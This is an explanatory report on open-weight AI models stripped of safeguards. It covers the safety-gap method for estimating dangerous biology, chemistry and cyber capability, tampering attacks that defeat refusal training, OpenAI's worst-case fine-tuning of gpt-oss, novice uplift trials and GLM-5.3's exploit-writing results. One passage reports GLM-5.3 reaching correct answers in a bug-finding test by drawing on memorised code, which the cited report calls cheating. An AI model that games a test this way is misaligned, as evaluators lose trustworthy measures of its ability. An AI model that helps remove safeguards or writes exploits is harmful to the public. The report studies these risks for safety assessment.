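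Even if WMDP scores in Yoruba existed, a low one would be hard to interpret. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, which assumes that the test detects the knowledge a model has. A model that scores low in Yoruba may still have that knowledge and give it to anyone who asks in English.

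## Biology, chemistry and cyber questions put to Llama and Qwen models

Most of the research so far measured either willingness or knowledge, and few of the requests concerned weapons or hacking. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, measured both in the same models, using questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They tested 11 models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model intact and again after removing its safeguards, and called the difference in estimated dangerous capability the safety gap.

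### Estimating the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues know of no test that compares answers to realistic dangerous requests with correct answers written by experts. Instead, they combine two measurements that are safer to make.

Willingness is the model's compliance rate on 283 biological, 312 chemical and 516 cyber requests. The team created these requests because existing test sets mostly cover ordinary crime. A DeepSeek model wrote them, a classifier removed those it labeled safe, and a judge model classified each answer as compliant or not.

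Knowledge here means the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Development cost more than $200,000. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the questions cover knowledge that leads to, resembles or forms part of something dangerous, and the developers removed any that an expert flagged as sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions. The version described in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

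Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, because the questions are harmless. To get a score even for a model that would have refused, the researchers checked which of the four letters the model rated most likely to start its answer, instead of having it write one.

They then multiply the two results:

dangerous capability = WMDP score × compliance rate

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

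Suppose a large model answers 85 percent of the biology questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of the biological requests. Its estimated capability is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. After its refusals are removed, its accuracy stays the same but it complies with 95 percent of the requests, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. A small model with the same 95 percent compliance that answers only 55 percent of the questions correctly would reach 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52.

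### Knowledge after removal

Deliberately removing refusals hardly affected what the models knew. The smallest Qwen model's biology score fell from 51 to 45 percent and its chemistry score from 37 to 32. No other model's score changed by more than two percentage points in any of the three subjects. These are the WMDP scores of some of the intact models:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
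| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 64% | 63% |

Every model scored highest in biology. The biology questions may be easier, so the scores don't show that the models know more about biological weapons than about hacking.

WMDP scores also didn't reflect some of the damage. The researchers altered most of the models in two ways and asked every version 100 trivia questions. One kind of alteration typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, though it had barely changed the WMDP scores, while the other left answer quality about the same.

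### Compliance before and after removal

The table gives compliance rates for each intact model and for whichever of its altered versions complied more often. Llama 3.1 405B and the smallest Qwen model each had only one deliberately altered version.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% → 67% | 3% → 61% | 3% → 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% → 85% | 5% → 75% | 3% → 90% |
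| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 98% | 2% → 99% | 1% → 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% → 100% | 41% → 99% | 19% → 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% → 99% | 21% → 99% | 12% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% → 80% | 6% → 86% | 5% → 87% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% → 51% | 78% → 57% | 73% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% → 92% | 67% → 90% | 58% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% → 99% | 39% → 99% | 21% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% → 100% | 18% → 100% | 21% → 100% |
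| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% → 98% | 20% → 99% | 21% → 99% |

Dombrowski and colleagues summarize the Llama results as a rise in compliance with biological requests from under 5 percent to as much as 95 percent. Four of the six intact Llama models complied with under 5 percent of these requests, but the two 70B models and every intact Qwen model complied much more often. After removal, the highest rates in the appendix are 98 to 100 percent.

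Intact Qwen2.5 7B complied with 43 percent of the biological requests. In Wang's experiment, the same model complied with 9.6 percent of general harmful requests in English. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Qwen's safety training may have covered ordinary crime better than biology, and some of the biological requests may also read like ordinary technical questions.

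Models can lose nearly as many refusals by accident. Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the biological requests before further training, but with 86 percent after training on harmless answers, many of which were refusals of harmful requests.

### The gap and the size of the model

Multiplying the rates for each version and subtracting gives these safety gaps:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
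|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
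| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The trend is clear up to 8 billion parameters but less clear above that. In biology, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B is wider than for either 70B model, because the intact 70B models refused less. The team left Llama 3.1 70B, which fits the trend worst, out of its charts, saying its results overlap with those of Llama 3.3 70B. The 405B model probably has a wider gap than the table shows. If its altered version had complied as often as the altered 8B model, its gap in biology would be about 0.81.

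A narrow gap can mean that the attempt to remove a model's safeguards failed, or that the model had few to begin with. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.10 in biology because the intact model already complied with three quarters of the requests. The 72B model has a wider gap. More than half of the difference arises because the larger model refuses more when intact, and the rest because it scores higher once uncensored.

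The uncensored model's own score is more useful than the gap for judging what an attacker could get. In biology, this score rises from 0.38 for the 1B Llama model to 0.73 for the 8B model and about 0.81 for the two 70B models. The corresponding scores are 0.24, 0.53 and about 0.65 in chemistry, and 0.26, 0.45 and about 0.56 in cyber.

Many newer models may have narrow gaps because they refuse so little. Reflection AI develops open-weight models, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how 13 recent models responded to 398 high-risk biology requests. Ten refused at most 35.9 percent. Of the other three, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3 percent and Beam refused 64.6 percent. More than a third of the requests concern legitimate research that could be misused, and some developers may want their models to answer those.

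### Scores from different questions

Multiplying the two scores assumes that a model is as likely to be able to answer a request it complies with as one it refuses. Suppose a model complies with 50 of 100 requests and can correctly answer 50 of the 100. The product is 0.25, but the share of requests it actually answers correctly could be anywhere from zero, if it complies only with requests it can't answer, to 0.50, if it complies only with those it can.

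This matters much less when a model complies with nearly every request. The altered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98 percent of the biological requests and scored 74 percent on WMDP. If it knew the answers to 74 percent of the requests, it must have answered between 72 and 74 percent of them correctly.

The larger uncertainty is whether a model that answers 74 percent of harmless questions correctly would do as well on dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would be too high if models know less about the dangerous material. WMDP's developers have some evidence that the scores carry over. They tested two models on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish, and both scored about as well as on the public questions. But the removed questions were also multiple-choice, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would answer an open-ended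 request.

### Limits of multiple choice

A model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25 for dangerous capability, because it would guess a quarter of the answers correctly. A standard correction subtracts 0.25 from the knowledge score and divides the result by 0.75. Without it, small models look closer to large ones than they are. In the worked example, the correction lowers the large model's knowledge score from 0.85 to 0.80 and the small one's from 0.55 to 0.40. This makes the large model twice as capable as the small one when both are uncensored, rather than about one and a half times as capable.

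Some of the biology questions can also be answered from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models saw only the answer options. All three chose correctly for 405 questions, 31.8 percent of the total. If they had guessed independently, that would have happened for only about 20. A model that answered all 405 correctly and guessed the rest would score about 49 percent, and the smallest Qwen model scored 51. The comparison is rough, because such a small model might miss clues that much larger ones use, but it suggests that scores around 50 percent are poor evidence of any knowledge of biology.

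*The WMDP Benchmark* cautions that a model with a high score may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. Users may also fail to get usable help from a high-scoring model. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Both models outscored human experts on written virology tests, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The trial had no group working without a model and didn't use uncensored versions, so it can't show how much help an uncensored model would give.

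### Newer models on the same test

WMDP came out in 2024, and newer models may all score too high on it to be distinguished. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) gives scores for four open-weight models, including Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta tested the original versions. If uncensoring affects WMDP scores as little in these models as it did in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, their uncensored versions would score about the same. The last column gives results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses.

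| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber | Virology test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 27.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 25.7% |
| Code World Model 32B | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 23.8% |

The biology part of WMDP no longer separates the best models. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b score about the same on it, and neither is much above the 85 percent that the older Llama 3.1 405B scored. On the virology test, gpt-oss-120b leads Maverick by 13 points, but the margin of error is about eight points for each model, so the true difference could be much smaller. gpt-oss-120b also did clearly better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, scoring 25.0 percent against Maverick's 15.9.

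Scores in cybersecurity are further apart, but they don't match practical ability. Of the four models, gpt-oss scored lowest on WMDP's cyber questions but solved the most Cybench exercises, 11 out of 40. Maverick scored highest and solved the fewest, seven. A difference of four exercises is small, but there is no sign that models with higher scores on the questions are better at hacking.

Models still differ on WMDP's chemistry questions, with scores from 58.6 to 78.2 percent in Reflection AI's tests. The top scorer, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, is only about five points above Llama 3.1 405B, a much older model. Like Dombrowski's team, Reflection AI scored the letter that a model rated most likely, so the model couldn't reason before answering. Such a test would barely show a newer model's advantage in working through a problem. Reflection AI cautions that a higher score doesn't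 demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

Harder biology tests may also soon stop distinguishing between the leading models. In Reflection AI's comparison, all the models scored between 48 and 61 percent on a test about handling human pathogens, and the top five were within a point of one another. The reference score for human experts was 31 percent.

### The gap outside English

Dombrowski and colleagues used English for both the harmful requests and the WMDP questions. Two of their models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are also in Wang's study of 14 languages, so we can roughly guess what their results would have been in other languages.

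Intact Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9 percent of general harmful requests in Yoruba. If it complied with biological requests at the same rate and scored 45 percent on a Yoruba version of WMDP (a figure invented for this example), the intact model's estimated capability would be 0.45 × 0.83, or about 0.37. With 98 percent compliance after removal, it would be about 0.44. The gap would be 0.07, a tenth of the gap in English.

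The gap would be narrow because Llama had hardly any protection in Yoruba to begin with. A safety gap in a low-resource language is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores being compared.

### Twenty-one models

Dombrowski and colleagues admit that two model families are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering.

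The team tried nine kinds of alteration on each model, with many different settings. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on whether they complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing their answers were. It counted only altered models that kept at least 90 percent of their original score on MMLU-Pro, the English exam that MMLU-ProX translates. This excluded some of the most compliant models, which were nearly useless. One alteration cut Qwen3 8B's exam score from 59 to 18 percent.

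All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74 for harmfulness while meeting the condition. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The attacks succeeded on all five defended models. One of these scored 0.12 lower than its undefended version, but before the attack it had scored only about 18 percent on the exam, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

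The University of Waterloo announced the results in August 2026 in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. In it, Saad Hossain, who led the study, says that current defenses don't seem strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe. Although the title refers to leading models, none of the 21 has more than about 8 billion parameters, and eight are base models, which never had refusal training. Large size probably doesn't protect a model, though. In preliminary tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

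The harmfulness score measures more than compliance, because vague answers lose points. But it doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a detailed and convincing mistake about chemistry would score well. Hossain and colleagues provide strong evidence that refusals can be removed from many models without much loss of general ability, but almost no evidence about what those models know about weapons. The study isn't entirely independent of the earlier one, because FAR.AI took part in both and both scored harmful answers with the same system. Neither team tried to make a model better at dangerous tasks through further training, so their results don't show the most a determined attacker could achieve.

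## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss and the laboratory evidence

A determined attacker could remove an open-weight model's refusals and also train it in the dangerous subject itself. OpenAI tried this on its own gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the extra training made the model better at biology but hardly better at hacking. Overall, it still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already released.

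These tests show what a model can answer, but people may still fail to turn its answers into results. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted real laboratory work, about half with help from the best AI models of the time. Those with AI help did not complete the main tasks more often than the others, although they got somewhat further.

### Simulating a well-funded attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released model, which a determined attacker would alter first. Testing an uncensored version, as Dombrowski's team did, is more realistic but would miss any capabilities that further training could add.

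Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, material on the dangerous subject and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker using OpenAI's best training methods, which few criminals could match. They made one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking, and published neither. They cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its score on a difficult science exam.

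OpenAI judged the results by its own Preparedness Framework, under which a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating a known biological threat. That is a definition of uplift, but OpenAI tested the models without any novices.

### Biology

The table compares the biology version of gpt-oss with human experts, with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The expert scores aren't averages. For the two tests about laboratory procedures, for instance, Wallace and colleagues used the score of an expert who did better than about 80 percent of the group.

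| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Written questions about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
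| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The unmodified gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. The other three tests consist of harmless questions that it seldom refused, so removing refusals could make a large difference only on the written questions.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to a web browser, which the model learned to use while answering. The special training in biology therefore added comparatively little. On the written questions, an unofficial online summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists 62.5 percent for gpt-oss with only its refusals removed and 71.5 percent for the fully trained version with a browser. On errors in published procedures, it lists 28.2 percent for the fully trained version and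 39.2 percent for o3.

The summary puts o3 slightly ahead on practical knowledge, as does OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, but the paper puts it slightly behind. The summary may contain mistakes. The paper and the card may disagree because the paper's tests used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's used the released one. A one-point difference in either direction hardly matters.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. According to OpenAI's card, SecureBio also tried longer tasks and probed the models by hand, and found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

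All of these tests concern biology. OpenAI's rules put chemical weapons in the same category as biological ones, but the tests would reveal little about a model's ability to help with chemical weapons.

### Hacking

For the hacking version, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 competition exercises in which players break into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level exercises it hadn't seen. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored three percentage points below o3.

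In the harder test, models had to plan and carry out multi-step attacks on five simulated networks. Every model scored zero without help. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports none even with hints.

Removing refusals and adding a browser, which had helped most in biology, were of little use in the hacking tests. The unmodified gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model made no attempt to use its browser 74 percent of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4 percent of the time. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, which had little to do with its knowledge of security.

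An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and Wallace and colleagues estimated how the score would rise with more. They modelled the share of exercises solved within *k* attempts as

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail for the same reason. If *p* is 0.2 and the attempts are independent (*α* = 1), a model would solve 93 percent of the exercises within 12 attempts at each. If *α* is 0.5, it would solve only 54 percent. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the actual results that the model they tested would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional exercises. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an attacker targeting a live system would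 probably attract attention first.

These are results for a 2025 model, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then.

### The decision to publish

OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking release was acceptable. The trained gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. Other open-weight models were also nearly as good at biology, so releasing another would add little risk.

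The first reason left only a modest margin. In July 2025, weeks before the release, OpenAI had treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology.

The second reason depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the trained gpt-oss was generally better than R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing. According to the model card, these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not stand out. OpenAI would have had a weaker case if it had finished testing before their release.

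The comparison was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues trained only their own model for harm. They acknowledge that this understates what the other models can do. This supports OpenAI's decision, since gpt-oss may have added even less than the scores suggest, but it also means an attacker could probably have got more out of the existing open models than anyone had measured. They share the concern of Bengio's team that many small increases in risk can add up.

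OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss. Its training material was limited, its tools were simple, and it didn't try restoring the hazardous material it had filtered out of pretraining. But using more computing to ask each biology question several times and take the most common answer didn't help.

### Criticism from outside reviewers

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI showed its methods to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

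In its own account of the review, METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, considers that OpenAI fully carried out five of METR's six most urgent ones. The sixth was to state clearly what results would count as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them.

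This is a serious gap, because the verdict on o3 had depended heavily on one test. According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations, all except the test about errors in published procedures. One recommendation was to drop that test from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated the models' performance, and added the test with unpublished procedures. o3 falls short of the experts on that added test too, so the verdict no longer depends on a single test.

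METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days, and didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. The review also didn't consider attackers who could build on somebody else's expensive work. METR's example is a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR deleted a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions didn't change.

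### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift directly. The trial ran for eight weeks from late June 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

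An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Each group worked in its own space, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and measuring RNA. All the materials, including the virus, were harmless to people. The participants received a goal for each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was how many completed all three middle tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

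The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Hong and colleagues don't describe removing the models' refusal training, so these weren't uncensored models in the usual sense. But refusals probably made little difference, since the tasks were harmless and the classifiers were off.

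Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four main and later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people with models than without completed the step.

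These secondary results are less certain than they look because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, and chose some of the analyses after seeing the results. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a person with access to models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

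### Why the models didn't help more

Some of the mistakes came from the models, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their work and asked what had gone wrong. Heavy users of the models were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

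Experts had expected a larger effect. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the main tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an article by Active Site, the organization behind the trial, describes the results as a snapshot of mid-2025 for comparison with later models.

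### Higher scores on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift when the work was done entirely on a computer. Novices with language models did better on biosecurity tasks than novices limited to internet searches. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, reports that the novices with models even outperformed trained experts on several tests. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, so novices can apparently get a lot of such help without an uncensored model.

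The study's headline figure is that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so novices still got most answers wrong even with the models. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, and the 4.16 may include a statistical adjustment.

The results of the two trials are compatible, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a model into a test but still contaminate the cells or fail to notice that they are dying. The test questions may also make the models look more useful to novices than they are. Hong and colleagues note that experts write such questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer.

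Novices can also fail on paper, as most did in Reflection AI's small trial with newer open-weight models.

### What a null result from 2025 can show

The trial by Hong and colleagues makes a very large uplift from language models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models would complete the main tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main measure, the data are compatible with models making success up to 2.62 times as likely. If 6.6 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, that would mean about 17 percent with a model.

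The result also comes from older models. Even with the longest estimated lag, ten months, the best open-weight models of December 2026 would match closed models from early 2026, which are newer than any in the trial. These open-weight models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in molecular cloning. Better answers would be less help to someone with poor laboratory technique, though a model that can interpret photographs might help with that too. The trial is a better guide to what most uncensored models could do, because they are much smaller than the leading models.

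Refusals probably played little part in the trial, so an uncensored model of the same ability would presumably have produced similar results. It would have an advantage in dangerous work, where an intact model might refuse, but the trial can't show how large that advantage would be. The trial also didn't cover buying materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. It doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who could spot the model's mistakes and ask better questions.

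The worst-case tests are also specific to 2025. Extra training may have added little to gpt-oss partly because OpenAI had already trained it extensively. A model with less training might have more room to improve. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

Neither uplift trial tested chemical weapons. Hong and colleagues accepted only people who could follow technical instructions in English. Their internet group could use a huge supply of English textbooks and videos, so uplift could be quite different for people who read only Yoruba or Tajik.

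## GLM-5.3 and the use of uncensored models in cybercrime

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss couldn't break into a single simulated network without help, even after extra training in hacking. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. On September 29, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on the Chrome browser's code almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

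High test scores don't show that criminals use a model. The best evidence on whether criminals use uncensored models comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which traced such models to 52 websites and 32 listings on underground forums. These sites and listings show that services are on offer, but not whether anyone has used them to attack someone.

### Turning bugs into attacks

Nearly all large programs contain bugs, and some bugs let an outsider make the program do things its developers never intended. An exploit is code that uses a bug in this way. Finding a bug and writing an exploit for it are different skills, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on writing exploits.

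One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. It uses 41 bugs that Google has already fixed in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. For each bug, the model receives a version of V8 that still has the bug, along with the fix, and tries to take control of V8. A program checks the result, so the scores don't depend on a judge model.

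The other test has 100 tasks involving open-source programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service checks for bugs. The model has to take full control of what a program does next. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives Anthropic's results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known V8 bugs | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Full control of open-source programs | 4% | 6% |

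### How much the small differences show

GLM-5.3 scored 1.5 percentage points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If every attempt were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points either way, so GLM-5.3 could be anywhere from three points better to six points worse. The result is consistent with the models being equally able or with Mythos Preview having a modest lead.

The totals also don't show how many different bugs each model could exploit. The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 bugs. A model could reach 50 successes by exploiting five bugs every time or by exploiting most of them once or twice. An attacker would much prefer a model of the second kind, because it has some chance against most bugs and the attacker can keep trying.

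On the other test, the scores of 4 percent and 6 percent differ by two tasks, if each model attempted each task once. That difference is far too small to rank the models.

Anthropic gives more weight to the fact that the newer models scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, both scored zero on the open-source programs, and Anthropic concludes that the newer models have crossed a threshold. That is probably right, but 100 tasks is a small sample for measuring rare successes. A model that could do 2 percent of such tasks would still score zero about 13 percent of the time. The ExploitBench result is stronger evidence, because 50 complete exploits are too many to be due to chance.

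Some of GLM-5.3's successes may come from memory. Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that the security company Irregular planted bugs in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which can reveal what has changed. Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models. Memory of the original code would help less on ExploitBench, where the model receives the fix anyway, but at least one of the 41 bugs has publicly known exploits that a model could have seen in training.

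One Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. According to Vonk, the model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Because nobody knew about the bugs, the model could not have found them from memory. Anthropic reported them to the browser's maintainer. This is a single case with an expert in charge, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do, but it is closer to a real attack than either benchmark.

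### Three scores for one model

Other testers found a much wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on September 17. Z.ai had released its own scores in August, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. All three used ExploitBench:

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.2% | 13.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
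| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Anthropic counted complete exploits as a share of all attempts. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each bug and gave credit for partial progress. Z.ai's score is far too close to CAISI's to be a count of complete exploits per attempt, so it presumably includes partial credit too.

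Mythos Preview's success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that it had fully exploited 21 of the 41 bugs (51 percent) at least once in six attempts. In September, it succeeded in 13.7 percent of attempts. The first figure is almost four times the second, but the two are roughly compatible, because a model with a 13.7 percent chance against every bug would succeed at least once in six attempts against about 59 percent of them (1 − 0.863⁶).

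The table also shows that the two companies compared GLM-5.3 with different closed models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, from the spring, while Z.ai used Mythos 5, from the summer. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best US models in hacking. That fits Anthropic's results fairly well, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview four months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

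The gap seems to have narrowed. AISI estimated it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months for GLM-5.2. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, but it took only three months if GLM-5.3 counts as one.

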